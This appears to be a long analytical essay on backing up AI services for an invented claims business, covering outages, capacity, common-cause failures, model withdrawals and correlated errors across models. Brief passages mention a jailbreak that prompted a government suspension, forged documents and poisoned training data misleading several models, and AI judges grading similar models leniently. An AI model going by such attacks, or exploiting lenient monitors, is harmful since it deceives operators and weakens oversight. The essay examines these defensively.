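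An aircraft's computer can't check every command so easily, because the correct command may be unknown. Sha proposes checking whether the aircraft would remain in a state that the simple controller could handle. The system rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside those limits and lets the complex controller carry out the rest. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while the secondary controller uses methods from the older Boeing 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within the range where the secondary one can fly it.

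Sha's design is a reason to prefer a rules program to another large model. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's class slides on Sha's 2001 article, summarises the argument: reliability depends more on a simple, dependable core than on how different the components are. Dividing a fixed budget between different versions can make a system less reliable. A second provider's model adds a different component, but nobody has proved that it works correctly either. A short rules program is closer to the simple core Sha describes, although it could handle far fewer of the invented service's cases.

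The simple part must also run in time, work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for, and be protected from corruption by faults in the complex part. A rules program that relied on risk scores written by the main AI would fail the last condition. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the system under control so much that the original backup no longer works. Similarly, a sudden wave of a new kind of fraud might make the rules that the invented service's staff wrote for ordinary days ineffective.

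The greatest obstacle is checking the decisions. A program can confirm in one pass that a list is in order, but it usually can't quickly confirm that a refund decision is right. The operator can more easily check whether it could undo the decision. The operator might let any model hold a payment for a day or make a small provisional refund, but require a person's approval to close an account. It could also keep the main AI from making promises, such as a reply within the hour, that the backup and the human reserve could not keep. Sha points out that his sorting system would still give correct results if a person did the sorting, and similar checks could catch some of the human reserve's mistakes.

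### How large must the backup be?

A billion tokens a day is about 11,600 a second on average. If cases arrive at twice the average rate in the busiest hour, the backup has to process about 23,100 tokens a second. The number of servers it needs depends on how fast each one runs the chosen model. The speeds in the table are invented, so an operator would need to measure the real speed with its own model and cases.

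| Tokens per second on each server | Servers for average volume | Servers for twice the average | Servers for the urgent 5% at twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The operator would want at least one spare server in case another broke down, but a backup for the urgent cases alone would still need only two or three machines at any of these speeds. An operator that could not afford to duplicate the whole service might still be able to run an open-weight model for the urgent twentieth of its cases, provided the model handled them well enough.

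A language model reads many tokens at once but writes its answer one token at a time, so its published writing speed is lower than its reading speed. If the model reads 4,500 of the 5,000 tokens in each case and writes the other 500, it writes only about 1,160 of the 11,600 tokens the whole service handles each second. An operator that compared a published writing speed with the full 11,600 would buy about ten times as many servers as it needed. If it used a reading speed instead, it could buy far too few.

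With a rented model, the provider's limit on requests matters more than the number of servers. As a backup, Pandey and Singh tried a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, Gemini accepted a few requests and refused the rest. Their software waited exactly two seconds after each refusal before trying again, so nearly all the requests arrived together each time. A hundred conversations retrying at that rate would send 3,000 requests a minute. The software eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

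A retry storm occurs when many clients resend refused requests at once and add to the load on a struggling provider. One remedy is to make each request wait about one second after the first refusal, then two, four and so on up to 30, with up to a second added at random to spread the requests out. Another is a circuit breaker, which rejects requests quickly when a provider is in trouble.

Spreading out the requests prevents the crash but doesn't increase the backup's capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations would still take almost seven minutes. The invented service receives 139 cases a minute, so even if each case took only one request, its queue would grow by 124 cases every minute. The backup could handle 21,600 cases a day, or 11% of normal volume. No operator of this size would choose a free account as its backup, but a paid account it rarely uses may also have a low limit.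 The operator needs a higher limit in its contract before a failure, because many other customers may request one during the failure.

The backup also needs spare capacity to catch up. If detection and switching take half an hour, about 4,200 cases will be waiting when the backup starts. To clear them within two hours while new cases keep arriving, it would have to process cases 25% faster than they normally arrive.

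### Returning to the main system

When the main system comes back, the operator should first give it test cases with known answers, because after a silent failure or a break-in, a prompt reply is little evidence that the system is working correctly. If the answers are right, the main system can take 1% of new cases, then 10%, then all of them. The backup can finish the cases it has already started so that they don't have to be handed over again.

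The routing software may need repair too. *Failure Atlas* includes a fault in LiteLLM's count of requests in progress. When a provider failed, LiteLLM sometimes kept counting the failed requests. The count eventually reached its maximum, and LiteLLM refused all new requests even though none were running. One user had to reset the counter by hand. A fault like this could keep a service down after the provider recovers.

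The operator then has to find the backup's mistakes. The main AI could reprocess a day's cases, using another billion tokens, and staff could review only those where the two systems disagree. If they disagreed on 4%, staff would have 8,000 cases to review. That is 1,600 hours of work, which the 308 people on shift in the smaller reserve could finish in a day. Staff would not find the cases that both systems got wrong in the same way.

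Once the main system has taken over again, the backup sits idle and its faults become harder to notice. Ranganathan and colleagues found that gaps in monitoring low-traffic endpoints delayed fault detection on the Microsoft platform. The operator can avoid this by always sending the backup a small share of real cases. One per cent would be 2,000 cases a day, enough to show within minutes that the backup had stopped working. Staff could also check a sample to see whether its answers were getting worse.

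## Do backup AI systems go down together with the main one?

A backup model that passes every test on an ordinary day can still fail from the same cause as the main system, so the protection it adds depends mainly on how often the two fail together.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess duplicated safety equipment, for example in nuclear power stations, estimate joint failures with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two systems is down for a fraction p of the time, and a share b of that downtime comes from causes that stop both. Common causes then keep both systems down for bp of the time. Each system is also down for (1 − b)p of the time for reasons of its own. If those reasons are unrelated, the separate failures overlap by chance for that fraction multiplied by itself. Both systems are therefore down together for about

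bp + ((1 − b)p)²

of the time. Take two systems that are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they share no causes of failure, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, which is 53 minutes. If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, shared failures alone take up 8.8 hours and chance overlaps add another 43 minutes. The table gives the result for more values of b, with p still at 1%.

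| Share of downtime with a common cause (b) | Hours a year with both down | Cases the invented service receives in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 7,300 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 14,500 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 43,000 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 79,000 |
| 50% | 44 | 367,000 |
| 100% | 88 | 730,000 |

When p is small, b is also roughly the chance that the backup is down when the main system is down. In the earlier example, where the second model fails in half of the events that stop the first, b is about 50%.

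An operator can use the formula to decide what to buy. With b at 10%, adding a third system that the same events would also stop saves only 42 minutes of downtime a year, because the 8.8 hours of shared failures remain. Replacing the second system with one that shares half as many causes of failure with the first saves more than four hours. Better reliability also helps less when the systems share causes. Halving p cuts the joint downtime to about half if b is 10%, compared with a quarter if they share no causes.

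### What is b for AI providers?

Nobody knows whether backup AI systems go down together with the main one. The largest set of evidence about failures in AI services comes from a single company. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. The paper leaves out the actual counts because of company policy. Even with those counts, one company's records could not show how often two companies fail together.

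Their results also suggest that p is harder to measure than it seems. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the serious incidents they studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, which a simple check that the service was responding could easily miss. An operator that calculated p and b from such checks would probably get both wrong.

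The operator could do somewhat better by sending both models the same test cases every minute and recording when each gave a wrong answer or no answer. But shared failures are rare. If p is 1%, b is 10% and a typical shared outage lasts three hours, the operator should expect about three a year. By chance it could easily see one in the first year and five in the second. It would need many years to estimate b well, and by then the providers would have changed their data centres and suppliers. Several operators could pool their records, but if they all used the same few providers, they would mostly be recording the same events.

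There is more evidence about two models from one provider. Six of the 156 Microsoft incidents described earlier, or 4%, affected more than one endpoint. That is a share of incidents, while b is a share of downtime, so b could be higher if the widespread incidents lasted longer. Faults that affect much of a provider's service are common enough to plan for. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) records a disruption on 6 May 2026 that reached its chat website, its coding tool and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic declared the problem over 82 minutes after its first notice. On 25 July, OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex returned errors at the same time. The Next Web counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days in *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

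### Three providers on one morning

The outages of 3 September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell a common cause from a coincidence. The times below are in US Pacific time, and most come from WIRED. The time when ChatGPT's later errors ended comes from a copy of OpenAI's notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
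|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6.23 am | 9.16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (xAI) | 6.30 am | 10.05 am | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7.43 am | 8.17 am, with further errors until 9.55 am | A routing error |

All three services had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, if we count only the routing error at OpenAI. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) put the overlap at 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of OpenAI's problems to Claude's recovery, so the figure appears to include the later errors. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching entry in Google's incident record.

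The overlap may have been less serious for operators than for chatbot users. The Claude and Grok outages also affected both companies' APIs, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's notices named ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, and its spokesperson said the routing error affected only some users. An operator whose software switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may therefore have had a working backup.

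Switching to an older Claude model would have been less useful. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's messages, which list Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the affected models, along with the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Two hours into the incident, Fable 5.1 had recovered but Opus 4.8 had not. Sonnet 5 was not on the list, and WIRED noticed only brief trouble with it shortly after 9 am. Anthropic did not explain why only some models failed, so an operator could not have predicted which one to keep in reserve.

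Journalists first suspected a failure at a cloud or network company that served all three providers. But Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A shared supplier without a public status page could still have failed.

The better clue comes from Memphis, where Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under its agreement with SpaceX, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). After the outage, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other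 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that the company did not name them or explain what had gone wrong.

Claude and Grok plausibly failed for the same reason, though nobody has confirmed this. Their problems began seven minutes apart, and Anthropic also rents capacity from other companies, so losing capacity in Memphis could have stopped some Claude models and spared others. But Anthropic announced that it had found the cause within 15 minutes of its first notice, and Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok did. Anthropic may have moved the work to other data centres, or it may have had a separate fault. It described the problem to Gizmodo only as an infrastructure issue and declined to comment to WIRED.

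OpenAI's trouble is easier to explain as a coincidence, because it began 80 minutes after Claude's and OpenAI gave a specific cause. If OpenAI had one two-hour incident every four days, a much lower rate than in that week of July, the chance of it overlapping a three-hour outage at another provider would be about one in twenty, which is small but not negligible. The two would overlap if OpenAI's incident began at any time from two hours before the other outage until the end of it, a window of five hours out of 96.

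If a failure at the Memphis site stopped both Claude and Grok, an operator that kept Grok as the backup for Claude depended on one site even though it had bought from two competing companies. Even one shared three-hour outage a year would raise the joint downtime in the formula from 53 minutes to nearly four hours. Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies cannot assess this risk unless providers are more open. He advised companies to map their dependencies down to the infrastructure their AI providers run on. An operator could at least ask each provider which data centres would serve its cases and who owns them, and put the answers in the contract.

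### When the shared supplier was known

A failure at Cloudflare disrupted several AI services on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare Outage*, a blog post by The Day After AI, lists ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity as the AI services hit hardest. It attributes the failure to a faulty file that Cloudflare used to recognise automated traffic. Cloudflare refreshed the file often, so the fault quickly spread to most of its regions. Cloudflare's newer software could not load the file and returned errors. Its older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots could have turned away real people. Cloudflare told Axios (2025) that it had no evidence of an attack.

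The models at OpenAI and Anthropic had not failed, but customers could not reach them normally. Comparing the two companies' models, chips and data centres would not have revealed the problem. If the operator's own website also depends on a company like Cloudflare, an outage there would stop customers from submitting their cases, however many working models the operator has.

A year later, on 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 and Outlook stopped working for many users. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft 365, Outlook down for thousands of US users, Downdetector shows* (2026) reported that the outage also disrupted the connectors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services use to reach customers' documents and emails in those products. Microsoft blamed a mistake in an earlier network upgrade, and service was still returning almost 24 hours later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage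 affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

If the invented service kept its case files in Microsoft 365, neither provider's model could have read them. A second model duplicates only one step in handling a case, so an operator has to trace everything the case needs from the customer to a decision, including the login system, the stored records and the payment system.

### Displaced demand

One provider's failure can also bring down another that shares nothing with it, because the first provider's customers all switch to the second. Suppose one provider has half the market and two rivals have a quarter each. If the large provider fails and all its users split evenly between the rivals, each rival's load doubles.

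More generally, if the failed provider has a share f of the market and its users move to rivals in proportion to the rivals' sizes, each rival's load grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A rival with 20% more capacity than it normally needs could take its share of those users only if the failed provider had no more than a sixth of the market. In practice, many users would wait instead of switching. But if the failed provider had half the market and only three in ten of its users switched, its rivals' load would still rise by 30%, which is too much for a rival with 20% to spare.

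People leaving ChatGPT during an outage may have overloaded other AI services on 4 June 2024. ChatGPT was down from 7.33 am to 10.17 am Pacific time, and Claude and Perplexity also had trouble but recovered sooner, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* quoted a message on Perplexity's site saying that it was getting a lot of questions and had reached its capacity. That fits a rush of people from ChatGPT, but the message could have been a standard notice shown for any fault, and nobody published traffic figures that would show which it was.

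Users on X also blamed ChatGPT's trouble on 3 September 2026 on people switching from Claude and Grok, which had failed more than an hour earlier. OpenAI's account mentions a routing error but no surge in traffic. Extra traffic can expose a routing fault, so both explanations could be true, but the company's only direct statement is evidence against displaced demand.

Microsoft documented the same process within its own network during the November 2026 outage. It first blamed high load in several regions. It later found that some servers had become unavailable, which strained the rest, according to BolNews' *Microsoft says global outage fixes not going ‘as expected’*. Some servers also failed their automatic health checks. Separate AI companies do not pass traffic to one another in this way, but their customers' software can increasingly switch traffic between them.

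Displaced demand could get worse as more operators follow Dai's advice to use several models. A person whose chatbot fails may try again later, but automatic failover moves an operator's entire workload to the backup within a minute or two. Thousands of operators with the same first and second choices would move at once. The beta-factor formula treats failures without a common cause as unrelated, so it underestimates the joint downtime if one failure can set off the other.

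A higher usage limit in the contract offers only partial protection, because a provider can promise its customers more in total than its machines can process. The operator would need capacity that is reserved for it and that the provider cannot sell to anyone else during a rush. The operator could also choose a less popular backup, but a small provider has fewer machines to absorb even a modest number of new customers.

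### Who lost access when governments intervened?

None of these outages would have exceeded the invented service's impact tolerance, but a withdrawal can last much longer. Its scope also differs, because an order may apply to one model, one company or one group of users, regardless of which data centres they depend on.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless it obtained an export licence. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, at whom the order was not directed.

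Customers had less than five hours to prepare. Commerce issued the order at 5.21 pm Eastern time, according to News Anyway. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9.59 pm. Instead, the script got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older model. An operator that had tested its work on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that night.

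Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud company would not have helped, because the suspension covered every customer worldwide, as McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform on 1 July, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had to wait. The government had let certain companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again a week earlier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, and the July restoration of Mythos 5 covered only approved American organisations. An ordinary insurer or a foreign bank cannot count on being among the first to regain access after a similar suspension.

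The hypothetical service would have received 3.8 million cases in those 19 days, and a human reserve that could handle 5% of normal volume would have left 3.6 million of them unhandled. Nearly any working model would have served those customers better, so the suspension is the clearest case for keeping a second model ready.

It is less clear that the second model would always remain available. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic argued that other models could reproduce the flaws the jailbreak revealed, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases from every leading developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a government that acted consistently could withdraw several companies' newest models at once. An older or less capable model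 would be more likely to stay available, as Opus 4.8 did.

The pattern was almost the opposite earlier in 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had pressed for limits on military use of Claude in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, and its talks with the Pentagon had failed. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to stop contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the restrictions, although an appeals court refused to suspend the label in a separate case.

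Other customers could still use Claude, but a federal agency could not have fallen back on an older Claude model, because the order applied to the whole company. It needed a different developer's model. An operator that works for the government should therefore ask which backups it could still use if its main supplier were banned. A private company with some government contracts may need to answer this separately for different parts of its work.

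A withdrawal can also be partial, stopping tool use but leaving ordinary chat running. The invented service would have little use for a model that could read a case but not look up the customer's records or release a payment.

### What does a self-hosted model escape?

An open-weight model on the operator's own machines avoids many of these common causes. The table compares three backups in the events of 2025 and 2026 for an operator that normally uses Claude. The last column contains inferences, since nobody has reported how a particular operator's own model performed.

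| Event | Older Claude model | Another provider's model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Possibly out of reach | Available if its provider did not need Cloudflare | Available |
| Order to federal agencies, early 2026 (if the operator is an agency) | Banned | Available | Available |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Available | Available | Available |
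| Outages of 3 September 2026 | Impaired, except for some models | Grok impaired, OpenAI's API possibly available | Available |
| Microsoft 365 outage, November 2026 (if the case files were there) | Unable to read the files | Unable to read the files | Unable to read the files |

Other companies' customers also wouldn't affect the self-hosted model, because nobody else can send work to the operator's machines. A government that banned the model would have to enforce the ban against each operator, while the order on Fable 5 needed one company's cooperation.

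Many organisations would do a worse job of keeping servers running than a large AI provider does, but a self-hosted model could still be down at the same time as the main system less often than a second provider would be. If the self-hosted model shared no causes of failure with the main system, the two would be down together only when their separate failures overlapped. With the main system down 1% of the time and the self-hosted one down 5%, the formula gives 4.4 hours a year. Two providers that were each down only 1% of the time but had a tenth of their downtime in common would be down together for 9.5 hours. The self-hosted model would have to be down for more than a tenth of the year to do worse than that.

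The calculation leaves out faults in the operator's own customer database, login system and routing software. These faults would also stop a backup model from another provider, so they do not change the comparison much, but they limit how much any second model can help. They are also the easiest common causes for the operator to find, since it owns the systems and can switch them off one at a time in a test.

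A self-hosted backup model can still fail along with the main system. An operator that runs an open-weight model on rented servers depends on the company that owns them, and the operator may not know whether its main AI provider rents space in the same building. Even machines in the operator's own office can fail with the main system if both depend on one internet connection. If the office loses power, the backup model stops and a human reserve can't work there either.

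## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Two models owned by different companies and run in different buildings can still give the same wrong answer to the same case. This does little harm during an outage, because the backup only has to answer about as well as the main system normally does. Shared mistakes matter most in a silent failure, because a backup that makes the same mistakes as the main model can't reveal them by giving different answers or correct them.

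The main model's confidence is a poor warning of mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) points out that a model can be wrong and certain, and then measures of its uncertainty look normal. The paper proposes checking how probable each answer is according to a second model, but this catches a mistake only if the second model would have answered differently.

Suppose the invented service's AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 3% of them wrong, or 6,000 a day. If a second model also got 3% wrong and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, both would be wrong on 0.09% of cases (0.03 × 0.03), or 180 a day. The first model's other 5,820 mistakes would show up as disagreements between the two. If the models made exactly the same mistakes, comparing their answers would reveal none of them.

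### Agreement beyond chance

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. It measures how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options, they would agree a ninth of the time. The table gives the results for two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford University's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

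| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Random picking is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Part of the agreement above that baseline probably comes from how people wrote the questions.

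The 60% also doesn't measure how many of the main model's mistakes a backup would repeat, because it leaves out every question that the second model got right. Suppose a main model gets 100 cases wrong. The backup gets 60 of those right and gives the same wrong answer as the main model in 24 of the other 40, which is 60%. The backup would correct 60 of the 100 mistakes, and comparing the two models would expose 76 of them, because their answers would differ in all but 24 cases.

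Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they named CAPA. In simplified form, if two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on a share of the questions equal to

c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

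The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to give the same wrong answer. If the models agree on a share A of the questions, their similarity is (A − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. For two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, c is 81.3%, so agreeing on 90% of the questions would give a similarity of 0.46. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident answer.

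### Does changing provider help?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend.

Kim and colleagues estimated the effects of accuracy and provider separately. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often, while sharing a provider added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the extra accuracy added five points, a shared provider nearly seven and a shared base architecture nearly eight. Models from different providers therefore gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often, though the models studied are now old.

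Using a backup model from a different provider may reduce shared errors less among the best current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models as judges that chose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using one as a backup for the other would have given an operator almost no protection from wrong answers.

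*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a fallback in programming, where models sometimes invent the names of software packages. A larger model from Meta's Llama family succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests that a small Llama model had failed, and it often invented the same names. The paper recommends a fallback from another family but doesn't test one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested one and found that it didn't help. A large Qwen model from Alibaba shared more errors with a Gemma model from Google than with a smaller Qwen model. An operator therefore can't assume that a model from another family will make different mistakes.

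Shared mistakes also weaken any monitor that uses one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). If the invented service's operator graded its main AI this way, it would probably underestimate that AI's errors.

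### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The benefit is greatest if the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

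Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

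The students had not copied from one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that N-version programming never works.

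*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

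Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

### Why voting still worked

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. Voting helped despite the shared faults because a group gives a wrong answer only when at least two of its members fail on the same case. One program failed on 10,469 cases, so the 429 shared cases were at most about 4% of those on which any program failed, and voting could remove nearly all the other failures.

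The averages overstate how much voting helped. That one program produced more than half of all the failures, and without it the mean for a single program would be about 173. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so any group with at least two of them always had a correct majority. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that had no failures. A randomly chosen group had a 68% chance of never failing, compared with 56% for a single program.

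Voting did little to prevent failures where programs shared a fault. The 5,452 groups that failed each failed on about 416 cases, and none failed on more than 419. Eighteen of the programs had each failed on between 100 and 1,000 cases. If these eighteen all failed on roughly the same 419 cases, every group with at least two of them would fail on those cases too. There are 5,406 such groups, very close to the 5,452 that failed.

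A backup that takes over from the main system runs alone, so other programs can't outvote its mistakes. If the main program were one of the eighteen and the operator picked its backup at random from the other 47, there would be a 36% chance that the backup was also one of the eighteen. Picking a reliable backup would help more than just picking a different one, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent, and the gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

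Voting can lower accuracy when many models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For the invented service, a vote among three models would also triple the daily work to three billion tokens.

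Adding more models has a limit too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, or about 3% of each. That was far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict, even with only one model from each provider. But the counts were small, and some answers in the answer key may have been wrong.

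### Trading agents in a simulated market

In a real service, mistakes can also come from the information that every model reads. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 situations that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend and the opinions of analysts. They measured how strongly each model's trades followed the gap, then compared the part of the trades that the gap did not explain. This part was more alike among more capable models, while sharing a provider had no clear effect.

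The result on providers is weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, and at most four of them could have shared a provider, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The similarity limits what an operator can gain by averaging several models. If their leftover errors each have variance v and the correlation between any two is r, the average of n models has variance

rv + (1 − r)v/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. In the experiment, v was about 0.021 and rv about 0.010, so three models would bring the variance down to about 0.014, and no number of models could bring it below about 0.010. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in estimating quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a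 correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Ross and colleagues then simulated trading in one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one AI model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone.

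Each simulation used copies of one model, so the market runs did not test whether a mix of providers would have done better. But the false comments misled all three models that the researchers tried separately. The effect sizes are uncertain because the market had a single asset and the researchers ran each condition only three to five times. The mechanism would still apply to the invented service, because if someone added a forged letter to a customer's file, the main AI and the backup would both read it.

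*Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that some attacks on one model also work on others. False material in public training data can also affect several developers' models at once. An operator that switches models during an attack may therefore move its cases to another vulnerable system. It would do better to check a suspicious document against a source the attacker can't reach, such as the landlord or hospital that supposedly issued it.

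Several accurate models can also all fail on the same rare group if the data they share contain no example of it, as Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose one case in 10,000 is of a rare kind, which would be 20 a day at the invented service. A sample of 10,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. If the operator adapted both its main model and its backup with such a sample, neither would learn the rare kind, and training a third on the same sample wouldn't help. With 50,000 cases, the chance of having none falls below 1%.

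### Is a weaker backup more independent?

If the most accurate models share the most mistakes, a weaker backup might make more mistakes overall but fewer of the same ones as the main model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provides the clearest support for this. It found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones.

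The effect on the invented service depends on both the correlation and the error rates. If two models are wrong on shares p and q of yes-or-no cases, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a share equal to

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table compares a strong backup with a weak one, using the two correlations above and invented error rates: 3% for the main model and the strong backup, and 8% for the weak backup. Correlations from a benchmark may not hold for insurance claims or blocked payments.

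| Backup | Its errors a day | Errors shared with the main model | Share of the main model's errors it repeats | Cases where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (correlation 0.42) | 6,000 | 2,620 | 44% | 6,750 |
| Weak (correlation 0.07) | 16,000 | 1,130 | 19% | 19,740 |

The strong backup is clearly the better replacement during an outage, because it makes 10,000 fewer mistakes a day. The weak backup exposes about 1,500 more of the main model's mistakes when used as a check, but it also disagrees with the main model on about 13,000 more cases, so staff would have to review nearly nine extra cases for each additional mistake they found. The smaller human reserve can review about 10,000 cases a day, enough for the strong backup's disagreements but only half of the weak one's.

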